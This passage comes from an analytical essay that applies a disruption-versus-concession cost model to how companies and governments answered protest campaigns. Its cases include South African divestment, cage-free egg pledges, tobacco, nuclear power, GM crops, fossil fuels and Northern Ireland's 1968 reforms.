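The sanctions law is less likely to have started the wave of exits. All 40 American exits in 1985 came before it, and Multinational Monitor (1985) reported that summer that more and more American companies were privately questioning whether to stay. The law may have sped up the exits of 1987, since a company that can't make new investments has less reason to wait for better times. But four months after Congress passed it, the government had yet to apply many of its measures, according to Multinational Monitor's *Keeping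 the Profit in Apartheid* (1987).

### General Motors and Mobil

General Motors announced in October 1986 that it would sell its South African business. Its chairman had said the company was "struggling desperately" there, and its South African sales and market share had dropped substantially over the previous year. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the business's 3,000 workers would keep assembling cars after the sale. Local managers bought the business, renamed it Delta and built General Motors models from imported parts, including German engines.

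In the formula, the subsidiary General Motors gave up had a low V, and the business it retained, K, was substantial, so its concession cost may have been close to zero. Campaigners counted the exit as a victory, but General Motors was losing ground so quickly that it might have sold without them.

Mobil had a much more valuable business and stayed until 1989. It owned a refinery and, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991), had 20 percent of the South African gasoline market. Time reported that Mobil had "staunchly refused" to join more than 170 American companies that had already left. When it sold, a South African mining company paid $155 million for operations that Time valued at $400 million.

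If the business was worth $400 million to Mobil, and Mobil did no further business with the buyer, leaving cost it $245 million. At a profit of 20 cents on each dollar of sales, Mobil would have had to lose more than $1.2 billion in sales to a purchasing ban before staying cost more than leaving. By this measure Mobil was a resister, and its long refusal to leave is what Luders would expect.

A tax change that Congress passed in late 1987 best explains why Mobil eventually left South Africa. Until then, an American company could subtract the taxes it paid there from its American tax bill. If a subsidiary earned $100 and paid $50 of it in South African tax, the parent owed no further tax and kept $50. After the change, the parent also owed American tax on the remaining $50, which at the 34 percent rate of the time left it with $33.

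A South African owner would still have kept the whole $50. The tax change therefore lowered the value of the business to Mobil, but not the price a local buyer should have been willing to pay. If it reduced the value to Mobil by a third, from $400 million to about $265 million, the cost of selling for $155 million fell from $245 million to about $110 million. The recession gave companies less reason to sell than the tax change did, because it had made South African businesses less attractive to buyers as well as owners.

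Time attributed Mobil's decision to the tax change. In the Los Angeles Times' *Mobil Selling Its South Africa Units for $155 Million*, Mobil gave a broader explanation that included laws Congress was still considering. Mobil had reason to blame legislation rather than admit that protesters had worn it down, but it had put up with the protests for years, and the tax change was new. The tax change also came out of the campaign, because its supporters in Congress intended it to drive American companies out of South Africa.

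Decisions differed widely even among oil companies. Exxon's South African affiliate withdrew at the end of 1986, more than two years before Mobil (South African History Online, 2012). Royal Dutch/Shell stayed, although American campaigners began a national boycott of it in January 1986. *The Cost of Doing Business In South Africa* (Walker, 1986) lists the main American labor federation and the National Organization for Women among the boycott's supporters. Shell's American company hired consultants who had helped Nestlé fight a boycott over baby milk.

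Minefee, in *Activists at Bay*, argues that Shell's efforts to justify its presence in South Africa strengthened its decision to stay. The cost model does not obviously account for this, because it treats a company's reply to its critics as a result of the decision rather than one of its causes. Shell's parent was British and Dutch, so the change in American tax law gave it no comparable reason to sell, which may also have influenced its decision.

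### Shareholders and share prices

Divestment may have achieved little through share prices, but large investors could still influence a company. *South African Disinvestment* (Feigenbaum and Lowenberg, 1988) found that companies were more likely to leave South Africa if institutions such as pension funds owned much of their stock. Those companies were also more likely to have joined fair-employment programs for their Black workers. Investors who could vote and question managers may therefore have had more influence than investors who sold. Alternatively, institutions may have owned more of the big, well-known companies that were also the easiest targets for boycotts.

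Several researchers used share prices to estimate whether leaving South Africa paid. They compared each company's return around the day it announced its exit with the return expected from the market's movements. The difference is an estimate of what investors thought the news was worth. If investors already knew both costs and the decision surprised them, the company's value should change by about D − C, the disruption cost it avoids minus the concession cost it pays.

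Studies disagree about how share prices responded when companies announced they were leaving South Africa. Posnikoff (1997), in *Disinvestment From South Africa*, found that prices rose. Meznar, Nigh and Kwok (1994), in *Effect of Announcements of Withdrawal from South-Africa on Stockholder Wealth*, found a significant fall, particularly for companies that left early. Ngassam also found a fall, averaging 1.01 percent on the day of the announcement, but it was larger, at 1.28 percent, for companies that left after 1985. He suggests that late leavers had to sell at "fire sale" prices.

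Ngassam's figures don't support that explanation very well. Shares in the post-1985 group rose on two of the three days before the announcement, so they gained about 0.3 percent over the four days. His separate results for large and small sales also imply an average fall of about 0.5 percent for all 63 companies, half the fall he reports. And a company with 1 percent of its assets in South Africa could have given them away and lost only about 1 percent of its value, so bad sale prices alone can hardly explain a fall that large.

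A later paper, *Announcements of withdrawal from South Africa revisited* (Meznar, Nigh and Kwok, 1998), concludes that the timing of an announcement is critical to understanding its effect. This is plausible, since early withdrawals surprised investors more often than later ones did. But a fall in the share price would not prove that leaving was a mistake, because the announcement might have revealed that the subsidiary was doing worse than investors thought, or that the company was losing more contracts. The studies therefore don't settle whether leaving was cheaper than staying, though they suggest that the difference was small for most companies.

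### What the companies gave up

Most of the businesses kept operating after their foreign owners left. The Anti-Apartheid Movement cites estimates that South African corporations bought about half of the former foreign subsidiaries and that local managers bought another 28 percent. IBM's former subsidiary changed its name and continued to sell IBM computers. Barclays' former bank could still borrow from Barclays to finance trade.

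The British computer company ICL went furthest in appearing to leave South Africa while staying. In January 1988 it merged its South African subsidiary with a local company, which reduced its stake from 93 percent to 47 percent. It told the British press that it had sold "a substantial share," but an internal memo described the sale as made "whilst maintaining control."

Companies could take the royalties from these ties out of the country at the ordinary exchange rate, avoiding the 25 percent discount on the proceeds of a sale. Campaigners also found supply contracts harder to trace than a factory with the company's name on it. Japanese companies had traded with South Africa through such ties since 1965, when their government banned direct investment there.

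Continuing ties made companies more willing to leave but made their departures less damaging to the South African government. Even a complete sale took less money out of the country than campaigners might have hoped. Under the exchange rules, a departing company could in principle convert its money into foreign currency only when a new investor brought some in, so heavy selling mainly lowered the price sellers received. Companies found ways around the rules, for example by paying themselves very large dividends before they left. Those payments and South Africa's loan repayments probably drained more foreign currency than the sales did.

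A company's exit could hurt Black workers while barely affecting the government. Feigenbaum and Lowenberg warned that the companies most likely to leave were the better employers, and that less progressive owners would replace them. Mobil's workers disputed the terms of its departure for two months. The Los Angeles Times' *Model May Be Set for Future Disinvestment* reported that they won at least $716 each and a promise of no layoffs for a year. The payments totaled $2.3 million, about 1.5 percent of what Mobil received for the business.

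The exits may have mattered more for what companies stopped doing in politics. British companies in South Africa had led the lobbying in Britain against sanctions, and South Africa's finance minister, Barend du Plessis, worried about losing such allies. He told parliament in 1987 that a foreign company with investments to protect would act against a sanctions bill, but one that had sold up "sits back with its arms folded." His point is close to Young and Schwartz's argument that pressure on companies can weaken opposition to a law. The argument applies best to companies that had stopped doing business with South Africa altogether. A company that still shipped engines or computers to its former subsidiary would lose those sales under a trade ban, so it had some reason to fight one.

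## Campaigns against an industry's main product

Most American companies that left South Africa gave up a small part of their business and kept selling the same goods elsewhere. Campaigners against smoking or coal demand much more. A core-product demand like theirs would end or reduce sales of a firm's main product, so granting it in full can cost nearly as much as the firm is worth.

Let V be the value of the whole firm, s the share of that value that comes from the product, and R what the firm can recover by selling its equipment and brands or putting them to other uses. The cost of giving up the product is

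C = sV − R

Suppose a $20 billion company gets 95 percent of its value from cigarettes and could recover $2 billion from its factories and brands if it stopped selling them. Giving up cigarettes would cost it $17 billion. A pharmacy chain also worth $20 billion might get 2 percent of its value from cigarettes, so giving them up would cost it at most $400 million.

Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so protesters would have to threaten 85 percent of the cigarette company's value before conceding became cheaper. The protesters have a better chance if taxes or lawsuits make the product less valuable. If the cigarette business were worth only $3 billion, giving it up would cost $1 billion.

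### Cage-free eggs

Animal welfare groups have asked food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. This is a bounded demand, meaning the company can estimate in advance the most it will have to pay. A restaurant chain with $500 million in sales might spend $5 million a year on eggs. If cage-free eggs cost 30 percent more, switching would cost the chain an extra $1.5 million a year, which it could cover by adding three cents to the price of each $10 meal. Egg farmers have to pay for new barns, but they can keep selling eggs.

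Sarfas (2025), in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*, counts more than 2,750 companies that had promised to remove cages from their supply chains. By July 2025, companies had kept 92 percent of the pledges due in 2024 or earlier. According to Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*, these pledges covered 1,147 companies, and 45.7 percent of American laying hens were living outside cages.

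The 92 percent figure is a share of pledges rather than of eggs, so a small bakery's pledge counts as much as a hotel chain's. It also excludes the many pledges due in 2025, some of which large companies have missed. Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare* reports that the grocery chain did not meet its 2025 deadline. Ohlemeier (2026), in *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust*, lists Hershey and Campbell's among the American food manufacturers that kept their promises, and Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods among those that removed theirs. The Humane League's *Tell Corporate Execs*, a campaign page, accuses six global brands, including Unilever and Aldi Süd, of abandoning their commitments.

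Companies have had most trouble keeping their promises in Asia. Mukha (2026), in *Company Perspectives On Cage-Free Egg Commitments In China*, reports that most businesses that promised cage-free eggs there by 2025 have not delivered. The table gives figures from three companies' own reports, collected in *Asia Left Behind* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), a press release about a protest in Bangkok.

| Company | Western markets | Asia |
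|---|---|---|
| IHG | 99.2% of US hotels in line with the pledge | 0% in Greater China |
| Marriott | 90.84% of egg spending at managed US hotels | 59.13% in Greater China |
| Unilever | 100% of eggs in Europe and North America | 7% in Asia and Oceania (2023) |

The switch probably costs more in Asia, where fewer farms supply cage-free eggs. Kraft Heinz now limits its commitment to North America and Europe and says it will monitor "availability and affordability" elsewhere. Campaigners may also have less influence over shoppers in Asia. Part of the success in the West is due to laws such as California's, which has banned the sale of eggs from caged hens since 2022. A pledge also costs almost nothing when a company makes it, and the expense comes years later, when the campaigners may have moved on to another target.

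### Tobacco

Most anti-smoking campaigners asked for warnings, higher taxes, advertising limits and smoke-free workplaces rather than a ban on cigarettes. All of these measures would reduce sales.

Boycotting cigarettes gave anti-smoking campaigners little leverage, because people who hated smoking didn't buy cigarettes anyway and addiction kept smokers buying them. In 1994, the campaign group Infact tried to get around this by calling a boycott of Kraft foods, which Philip Morris owned. The company spun off Kraft in 2007 but kept its cigarette business.

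Starting in 1954, cigarette makers paid for research and advertising that cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. Lawsuits eventually threatened them far more than boycotts did. In the 1990s, American states sued to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. Liggett, the smallest of the major companies with about 2 percent of the market, settled first. In November 1998, the four largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to stop using billboards and cartoon characters.

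The collective settlement was enormous, but the companies could survive it, and every producer could keep selling cigarettes. The payments averaged $8.2 billion a year, or about 36 cents on each of the 23 billion packs that Americans then bought annually. The leading companies immediately raised prices by 45 cents a pack. They still worried that rivals outside the agreement would undercut them, so the states passed laws requiring those rivals to set aside similar sums.

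Americans bought about 640 billion cigarettes in 1981 and 190 billion in 2021. Taxes, price increases, smoking bans and health warnings explain much of the fall, and campaigners helped bring about several of these. But no major producer stopped selling cigarettes, and higher prices kept the business profitable.

CVS, an American pharmacy chain, stopped selling tobacco in 2014, though it expected to lose $2 billion a year in sales out of more than $120 billion. It wanted to sell more health care, which may have made its concession cost even lower. The effect on tobacco producers was probably small, because smokers could buy the same brands at a gas station.

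### Nuclear power

Opponents of nuclear power wanted utilities to stop building reactors and close the ones they had. Utilities sold electricity, which they could generate in other ways, but they could not recover the money they had already spent on half-built reactors.

Delay was therefore expensive. A utility pays interest on what it has spent while the unfinished plant earns nothing. If it has spent K at an annual interest rate of i, a delay of n years adds

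K × ((1 + i)ⁿ − 1)

At 10 percent interest, a four-year delay adds about $930 million to a plant on which the utility has already spent $2 billion.

In May 1977, police arrested 1,414 people who had occupied the construction site of a nuclear plant in Seabrook, New Hampshire. The occupation did little to stop the work. But state law later barred the utility from charging customers for the plant until it produced power, and Massachusetts delayed the operating license by refusing to help plan an evacuation. The utility had expected to build two reactors for less than $1 billion. It canceled one in 1984 and went bankrupt in 1988. The other opened in 1990 at a cost of about $6.5 billion.

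Opponents on Long Island, New York, stopped the Shoreham nuclear plant after it was finished. Suffolk County refused in 1983 to take part in an evacuation plan, and in 1989 the utility agreed to close the plant before it had entered commercial service. The plant had cost about $6 billion, but the state let the utility recover much of that from its customers, which made the concession much cheaper for shareholders.

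American utilities canceled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. Protests were only part of the reason. Electricity demand also grew more slowly than utilities had forecast, interest rates rose, and regulators required costly changes after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. Opponents had less success against operating reactors, which were fairly cheap to run once utilities had paid for them. Nuclear plants still supply nearly a fifth of American electricity.

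Germany closed its reactors by law. A coalition that included the Green Party passed a phase-out in 2002. A later government extended the plants' lives in 2010 but reversed its decision after the Fukushima disaster in 2011. The last three reactors shut in April 2023. Utilities had sued over the phase-out, and the government agreed in 2021 to pay them about €2.4 billion in compensation.

### Genetically modified crops

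Campaigners wanted farmers to stop growing genetically modified (GM) crops and food companies to stop using them. This demand threatened the future of seed companies that had invested heavily in GM crops, such as Monsanto. A supermarket, however, could meet it by selling the same cookies made with non-GM soy.

*What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich, 2018) describes how pressure on supermarkets affected seed companies. Iceland Foods, a British chain, announced that it would stop using GM ingredients in its own-brand goods. Nearly every major supermarket chain and food manufacturer in Europe then did the same. Farmers elsewhere avoided GM seed because European buyers might refuse the harvest, and seed companies cut back their plans.

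Suppose a supermarket chain with $5 billion in sales can replace its GM ingredients for $2 million a year. If keeping them would reduce sales by even half a percent, the chain would lose $25 million in sales, or $5 million in earnings at 20 cents of earnings per dollar of sales. It should replace the ingredients at once, even though the same decision by every chain could ruin a seed company's prospects in Europe.

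The chains were also competing over food quality, so one that dropped GM ingredients could hope to win customers from its rivals. Unlike Birmingham's merchants, who had feared moving first, a supermarket had reason to worry about being the last to drop them.

Shoppers were at first willing to buy genetically modified (GM) food. In the summer of 1996, Zeneca's tomato paste, labeled "genetically altered," outsold its competitors in Britain. But trust in official assurances about food fell after the British government announced an outbreak of mad cow disease that March. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46 to 65 percent in France and from 51 to 81 percent in Greece.

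Governments closed the market further. Campaigners helped sympathetic countries, such as Austria and Denmark, find scientific grounds for questioning each application to sell a GM product. By 1998, these questions had halted the European Union's approval system. The EU formally lifted the resulting moratorium in 2004, but in 2018 farmers there could still legally grow only one GM crop, a type of corn. Supermarkets that had already given up GM ingredients had little reason to fight the restrictions. This fits the argument in *A Neglected Mechanism of Social Movement Political Influence* that pressure on businesses can weaken opposition to a law.

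*Fighting "Frankenfoods"* (Schurman 2004) argues that the food industry's structure, including its economics, organization and culture, was a main reason the European campaign against genetically modified food worked. *Targeting capital* (Schurman and Munro 2009) found that similar movements effectively closed the British market to these foods but had a negligible impact in the United States. In Europe, food retailers were more concentrated than their suppliers, while in the United States, grain handlers and processors were relatively concentrated. A comparison of two countries can't isolate the effect of this difference, though, because Britain also had mad cow disease and a different political system.

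The American campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops had a slightly more than negligible effect. FoodAnthro's *Fighting for the Future of Food* reports that Monsanto abandoned GM potatoes and wheat because processors, retailers and restaurants were afraid of them. Customers might blame a restaurant for serving GM french fries, but they rarely thought about the corn fed to cattle. GM corn and soybeans, which go largely into animal feed and processed ingredients, spread across the country. China withdrew its GM tobacco between 1995 and 1997 after American cigarette companies worried that smokers would reject it.

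The campaign kept GM crops out of some markets but did not stop the industry from growing. Farmers worldwide planted 1.7 million hectares of GM crops in 1996 and 185.1 million in 2016.

### How protest affected German drug companies

Drug companies were harder to pressure through their buyers, because doctors chose most of the products. In *From Streets to Suites*, Weber, Rao and Thomas (2009) studied six German companies that faced a movement against genetic engineering in the 1980s. They interviewed 18 executives, scientists, activists and lobbyists, and examined company documents, 295 newspaper articles and nine hours of television footage. They stopped their analysis at 1990, just before a federal law on biotechnology took effect, to separate the movement's direct influence from the law's.

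Protesters did not disrupt the companies' normal operations or start a successful boycott. Patients went on using imported drugs made by the methods the protesters opposed. But activists filed objections to new plants, challenged permits in court and gained an ally when Joschka Fischer of the Green Party became environment minister in the state of Hesse. Hoechst waited four years or more for approval in Frankfurt, which is in Hesse, while Boehringer Mannheim needed only months to win approval to expand a plant in conservative Bavaria.

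One executive told Weber and colleagues that launching a drug a year late reduced its total return by 30 percent, while going 50 percent over the development budget reduced it by only 10 percent. Suppose a drug would earn €100 million if launched on time and €70 million if launched a year late. If building the plant in France would cost an extra €10 million but avoid the delay, the company would earn more by building there. Hoechst's board decided in 1988 to make its future biotechnology investments abroad, and Bayer set up production in California the same year.

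The movement also weakened biotechnology's supporters inside the companies. A former research director recalled that some scientists did not tell their children what they worked on, because the children's teachers would criticize them. Executives from other divisions could cite public hostility when they wanted the money for their own projects.

The effect was greatest at companies that had other things to sell.

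| Company | Business | Local opposition | Success with new biotech drugs in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoechst | Chemicals and drugs | Strong | Low |
| Bayer | Chemicals and drugs | Strong | Low |
| BASF | Mainly chemicals | Moderate | Low |
| Schering | Mixed, then mainly drugs from about 1990 | Strong | High |
| Boehringer Ingelheim | Mainly drugs | Weak | High |
| Boehringer Mannheim | Mainly drugs | Weak | High |

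Executives at Hoechst could compare a risky biotech plant with a chemical product that would make money within two or three years. Executives at the specialist companies saw biotechnology as the future of their business and compared one biotech project with another.

The specialists also faced weaker opposition, so the table doesn't show which difference mattered more. Schering's case helps a little to separate the two, because the company succeeded despite being in Berlin, a center of the movement. It held back from biotechnology in the late 1980s, but after new managers took over in 1989, it sold several chemical businesses and bought two American biotech companies. It later had Boehringer Ingelheim make one of its drugs elsewhere in Germany. Schering's change of strategy therefore mattered, but the company partly avoided the local opposition rather than overcoming it.

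Weber and colleagues contrast their account with Luders's, which treats a firm as a single decision-maker. Their evidence about rival executives supports this criticism. But the difference between diversified and specialist companies fits the cost model well, since a company with good alternatives loses less by giving up a product.

### Fossil fuels

Climate campaigners want companies to stop opening new oil, gas and coal projects and eventually to stop producing these fuels. A producer that agreed would have to leave much of its most valuable property in the ground.

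Campaigners have therefore also pressured banks, insurers and investors. More than 1,600 institutions have made some commitment to sell their fossil fuel investments, though, as in South Africa, someone else usually buys the shares. Refusing loans or insurance can do more damage. Dozens of banks and insurers refused to support the Carmichael coal mine in Australia. Its owner, the Indian company Adani, paid for it with its own money and cut the planned initial output from 60 million tonnes a year to between 10 and 15 million. The mine began exporting in 2021.

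Producers' own promises to shrink have proved fragile. In 2020, BP said it would cut its oil and gas production by 40 percent within a decade. It weakened the target to 25 percent in 2023 and abandoned it in February 2025, when it raised planned spending on oil and gas to about $10 billion a year. Its shares had done worse than those of rivals, which had not followed it in promising cuts, and an activist investor was pressing it to change course.

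Courts have given campaigners mixed results. In 2021, a Dutch court ordered Shell to reduce its emissions, including those from the fuels it sold, by 45 percent by 2030. An appeals court overturned the order in November 2024, partly because other companies could sell the fuel if Shell stopped. A producer can also use the courts to make protest expensive for the movement. In March 2025, a North Dakota jury ordered Greenpeace to pay more than $660 million over protests against the Dakota Access oil pipeline, although a judge later cut the sum by about half.

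Opponents have also punished banks and investors for conceding. Texas passed a law in 2021 restricting public business with financial companies that boycott the energy industry, and a state school fund withdrew $8.5 billion from the investment firm BlackRock in 2024. Around the end of that year, the six largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a group of banks committed to cutting the emissions they finance. The alliance closed in October 2025. Fossil fuels may be a small part of a bank's business, but the concession cost rises quickly when a state government threatens its other business.

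Where coal use has fallen, the main causes have been laws and cheaper alternatives. Britain got about 40 percent of its electricity from coal in 2012 and closed its last coal power station in September 2024, after a carbon tax made coal uncompetitive. In the United States, coal's share of electricity fell from about half in 2005 to 16 percent in 2023, mainly because natural gas became cheap. Campaigners sped up some closures by fighting permits and pressing regulators to enforce pollution rules.

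Policy can also shift in an industry's favor. In February 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which had been the legal basis for federal limits on vehicle emissions. Global coal use reached an estimated record 8.85 billion tonnes in 2025.

### Producers that did give up a main product

Protest alone did not make a large producer abandon its main product in any of these four industries. The cases that came closest were in other industries and involved companies whose product had lost much of its value or that had something else to sell.

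Johns-Manville was the largest American producer of asbestos, a cancer-causing mineral used in insulation. It filed for bankruptcy in 1982 while facing about 16,500 lawsuits. By the time it emerged in 1988, it had left the asbestos business and was selling other building materials. The damages it expected to pay exceeded what it could earn from asbestos, and it could use its factories to make other kinds of insulation and sell them to its existing customers.

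Some GM seed producers also retreated. Schurman and Munro, in *Fighting for the Future of Food*, describe how some of the world's largest firms reduced their agricultural investment or sold their agricultural divisions in the late 1990s. Novartis and AstraZeneca, for example, combined their agricultural divisions in 2000 into a new company, Syngenta, which went on selling GM seed. Both parents were mainly drug companies by then, so they could leave agriculture without giving up their main product.

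The Danish energy company Ørsted is the most serious exception, because it replaced a business that was still legal and useful. Until 2017 it was called DONG, short for Danish Oil and Natural Gas. Protest played some part in its move away from fossil fuels. In 2009, the company gave up plans for a coal power station at Lubmin, Germany, after strong local opposition, and announced that it would move from mostly fossil to mostly renewable energy. It sold its oil and gas fields in 2017 for about $1 billion and stopped burning coal in 2024.

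Ørsted had several advantages that most oil companies lack. The Danish state was its majority owner, it had been building offshore wind farms since the 1990s, and governments subsidized them. It also found a buyer for its oil and gas fields, the chemical company Ineos, which kept them producing.

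## What a cost model can and cannot predict

It is easy to explain afterwards why Ørsted left oil and gas while BP went back to them, but harder to say whether anyone could have predicted the difference from their disruption and concession costs. That depends on whether outsiders can measure these costs and managers can estimate them. It also depends on whether managers care mainly about costs, whether a firm decides as one person would, and whether observers can tell when it has conceded.

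### Measuring the costs before the decision

The rule predicts nothing if a business's decision is the only evidence of its concession cost, because any decision would then fit the rule. Suppose a supermarket refuses to drop a product despite a boycott that costs it $10 million. A defender of the rule can say that dropping the product would have cost more than that. If the supermarket had given in, the defender could have explained that decision too, by saying that the concession cost less than the boycott.

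Luders avoided this by looking for evidence of what targets feared at the time. The rule can also be shown to be wrong even when nobody knows the exact concession cost. If one supermarket gives in to a boycott that costs it $10 million, a second one with the same products and customers should also give in to a boycott that costs it $20 million. If the second one holds out, a defender of the rule could reply that it differed in some hidden way, so researchers have to decide beforehand which differences would count.

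A useful model should also beat a simple guess. McDonnell, King and Soule (2015), in *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, followed 300 large American companies from 1993 to 2009 and found that 22.4 percent of the 210 boycotts against them ended in a concession. Someone who always predicted refusal would have been right about 78 percent of the time, so a cost model that was right 75 percent of the time would have done worse.

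Two studies already described come reasonably close to a fair test. Biggs and Andrews measured sit-ins and white opposition separately from desegregation, but they compared cities rather than individual stores. Turner and De Fazio found evidence of both disruption costs and concession costs in government papers, but only for one government.

The sociologist Brayden King, in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011), measured the disruption from American boycotts by the initial fall in the target's share price. He found that this fall depended more on the company than on the movement. Large companies were more vulnerable, and companies with spare resources less so. This supports Luders's decision to study targets as well as protesters.

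A fall in share price is an awkward measure of the disruption cost. Suppose a boycott would cost a company $50 million if it held out, and granting the demand would cost $2 million. Investors who expect it to concede should reduce its value by only about $2 million. If investors expect a company to choose the cheaper option, its value falls by the smaller of the two costs. A small fall could therefore mean either that the boycott is weak or that the demand is cheap to grant. The model predicts that the company will hold out in the first case and concede in the second.

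### Guesses, further demands and unexpected gains

Managers can misjudge the two costs, as many Southern merchants did, and they may also fear that one concession will invite others. Let q be the increase in the chance of a further demand if the firm concedes, and N what that demand would cost it. The firm should then concede only when

D > C + qN

Suppose a boycott would cost a firm $3 million and meeting the boycotters' demand would cost $2 million. If the firm considers only this demand, it should concede. But if conceding raises the chance of a later $10 million demand by 20 percentage points, the expected cost of conceding is $4 million and the firm should refuse.

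Shareholder proposals give some evidence on whether this fear is justified. A company can agree to a proposal, let shareholders vote on it, or ask the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, for permission to exclude it. McDonnell and colleagues combined these responses into a yearly score. If a company receives V proposals on social issues, agrees to P and fights N of them, its score is

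(the larger of P and N) × (P − N) / V²

A company that agrees to six proposals out of ten and fights two scores 6 × 4 / 100, or 0.24. The score runs from −1 for a company that fights every proposal to 1 for one that agrees to all of them.

Companies with negative scores faced the most boycotts and proposals, and those with a score of zero faced the fewest. A reputation for fighting therefore does not seem to keep activists away. But the companies that fought were also larger and more often in the news, and some may have become hostile because activists kept targeting them.

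Conceding could make later concessions more likely. McDonnell and colleagues found that companies under frequent pressure were more likely to publish social responsibility reports or set up board committees on the subject. They matched 121 cases of a company taking one of these steps with similar companies that had not. The companies that took the step became more willing to agree to later proposals, and the difference lasted at least four years. A manager who created a committee to protect the company's image may not have expected it to make future activists more successful.

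Some expected costs turn out to be gains. *Consuming Values* (Conway and Boxell 2026) used card payments covering about 20 percent of American consumption to study 116 controversial stances by companies. In the month after the best-known stances, people whose donations suggested that they agreed with the company spent 19 percent more there, while opponents spent 12 percent less. If all customers had previously spent the same amount and reacted this strongly, a company would gain sales if more than about 39 percent agreed with it.

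A stance that a quarter of consumers had heard about raised a company's revenue by an average of 3 percent in the first month, with no clear overall effect afterward. But companies tended to choose stances their customers already favored, so a company that gave in to a demand its customers disliked would probably do worse.

### William Craig and the cost of principle

Even perfect cost estimates would not predict the behavior of a target that cared more about principle than about costs. Turner and De Fazio tested this possibility in Northern Ireland, which then had its own government at Stormont within the United Kingdom. The governing unionists wanted to stay in the United Kingdom. A civil rights movement demanded fair access to jobs and public housing for the Catholic minority. It also demanded a vote for every adult in local elections, where the right to vote depended on paying property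 taxes.

On October 5, 1968, Irish television filmed police charging civil rights marchers with batons in Derry, and two days of rioting followed. British prime minister Harold Wilson then threatened to cut off financial support if Stormont did not settle the voting question. He also warned that the British government would impose universal suffrage if Stormont refused it. Stormont therefore risked losing both money and power if it held out.

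Conceding was dangerous too. Ministers feared violence from loyalists, who were militant unionists opposed to the movement, and a backlash from the voters who kept them in office. Universal suffrage would also give more votes to Catholics, many of whom opposed unionist rule.

The government wavered, as Luders would expect of a vacillator. On November 13, it banned most marches in Derry for a month. Nine days later, Prime Minister Terence O'Neill announced a reform package that promised fairer housing and abolished the extra votes businesses had in local elections, but omitted universal suffrage. O'Neill resigned a few months later amid a renewed loyalist threat, so the concession costs ministers faced were real.

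Turner and De Fazio conclude that the model wrongly predicted that William Craig, the minister of home affairs, would waver. He pushed for the ban on marches although the police had not advised it. When British ministers pressed him on voting, he proposed transferring important powers from local councils to Stormont, which would have made a local vote worth less. He later lost his cabinet post but remained a hard-liner for the rest of his life. Turner and De Fazio propose adding emotional and ideological costs to the model.

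Craig's case is weaker evidence against the model than this suggests. The target was the government, which behaved as the model predicted. Craig may also have faced different costs from his colleagues. If his supporters were unusually hard-line, he had more to lose by conceding, while the loss of British money would have fallen on the whole government. Turner and De Fazio consider whether he acted out of ambition, since his resistance later put him at the front of the loyalist movement. But he kept opposing the civil rights movement long after doing so could have helped his career, so conviction is the more likely explanation.

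Let I be the ideological cost of conceding. The amended rule is that a target concedes when

D > C + I

Adding I improves the theory if researchers estimate it beforehand, for example from Craig's speeches and votes before the Derry march, and then use it to predict which ministers will hold out. If they instead estimate I from the refusal it is supposed to explain, any stubborn target will have a large I, and the theory will be circular again.

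The amended rule also has to allow for people who concede despite their principles. Sidney Smyer helped arrange Birmingham's settlement while still calling himself a segregationist, so the term I was probably small for him compared with the damage to business. It could even be negative for an executive who privately agrees with protesters.

### Executives' politics

Employees' campaign donations provide a measure of a company's ideology that doesn't depend on how it responds to a particular protest. Gupta and Briscoe (2020), in *Organizational Political Ideology and Corporate Openness to Social Activism*, used this measure to compare how Fortune 500 companies responded to 558 protests between 2001 and 2015. Liberal-leaning companies conceded more often than conservative-leaning ones, even after controlling for the political slant of the issue.

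Cost could still explain part of this difference. A liberal company may have liberal customers and workers, who would punish it more for refusing and less for conceding. But the effect was stronger when a company's politics differed from those of its local community. If local pressure explained the result, a liberal company in a conservative town should have been less willing to concede. Beliefs inside the company therefore probably mattered, although large companies also have customers far from headquarters, whose pressure this comparison would miss.

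Activists may target a company partly because of its leaders' politics. *CEO ideology as an element of the corporate opportunity structure* (Briscoe, Chin and Hambrick, 2014) studied the formation of LGBT employee groups in major companies from 1985 to 2004, when joining one was risky. Employees were more likely to form a group under a liberal chief executive, especially a powerful one. The study did not test whether companies then granted the groups' demands.

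If activists avoid companies that they expect to refuse, the companies they do target will concede more often than a typical company would. The success rate then partly reflects the activists' choice of target, which makes the effect of pressure harder to measure. Sympathetic leaders can therefore affect a campaign before it imposes any costs, by making their company a more likely target.

### Who in the firm decides

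The rule treats a firm as one decision-maker, but the people in it gain and lose different things. Executives at German chemical companies could use protests against biotechnology to win money for their own projects. An employee group can also press a demand from inside the firm, and a board committee can consider it sympathetically.

A manager's personal costs can reverse the decision. Suppose holding out would cost a company $5 million and conceding would cost $8 million, so the company should hold out. Its chief executive, who owns 1 percent of the shares, would lose only $30,000 more by conceding. But if holding out adds 10 percentage points to the executive's chance of losing a job worth $20 million in future pay, it costs the executive an expected $2 million, so the executive should concede.

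Executives seem to face real risks when advocacy groups target their companies. In *The Role of Non-Governmental Organisations in Corporate Governance*, Selmani Herab (2025) linked such campaigns to forced departures of chief executives and changes in executive pay. Shareholders at targeted companies also cast more votes against management's proposals.

The single-decision-maker assumption works best for an owner who runs the business and bears most of the losses, as many Southern merchants did. In a large corporation, a researcher needs to know who can approve the concession and what that person would lose by approving it. This makes the model harder to use, but it still explains decisions by comparing costs. It also predicts that a company may change its answer when authority over the issue moves to a different department.

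### Promises and practice

Researchers also have to decide what counts as conceding. King describes two boycotts that show the difficulty. In 2001, Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition demanded that Toyota withdraw an advertisement that it considered racist. Toyota withdrew it and went beyond the demand by announcing plans to increase its minority-spending budget by 35 percent. In 1990, a Christian group boycotted Burger King for sponsoring television programs that it said attacked family values. Burger King bought newspaper advertisements declaring its support for "traditional American values on television," but it may have done nothing more.

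McDonnell and King describe a similar response, in which a company under boycott advertises its good works without acknowledging the boycotters' complaint. Counting this as a concession would overstate protest's success, but treating it as a refusal would hide that the company had felt some pressure.

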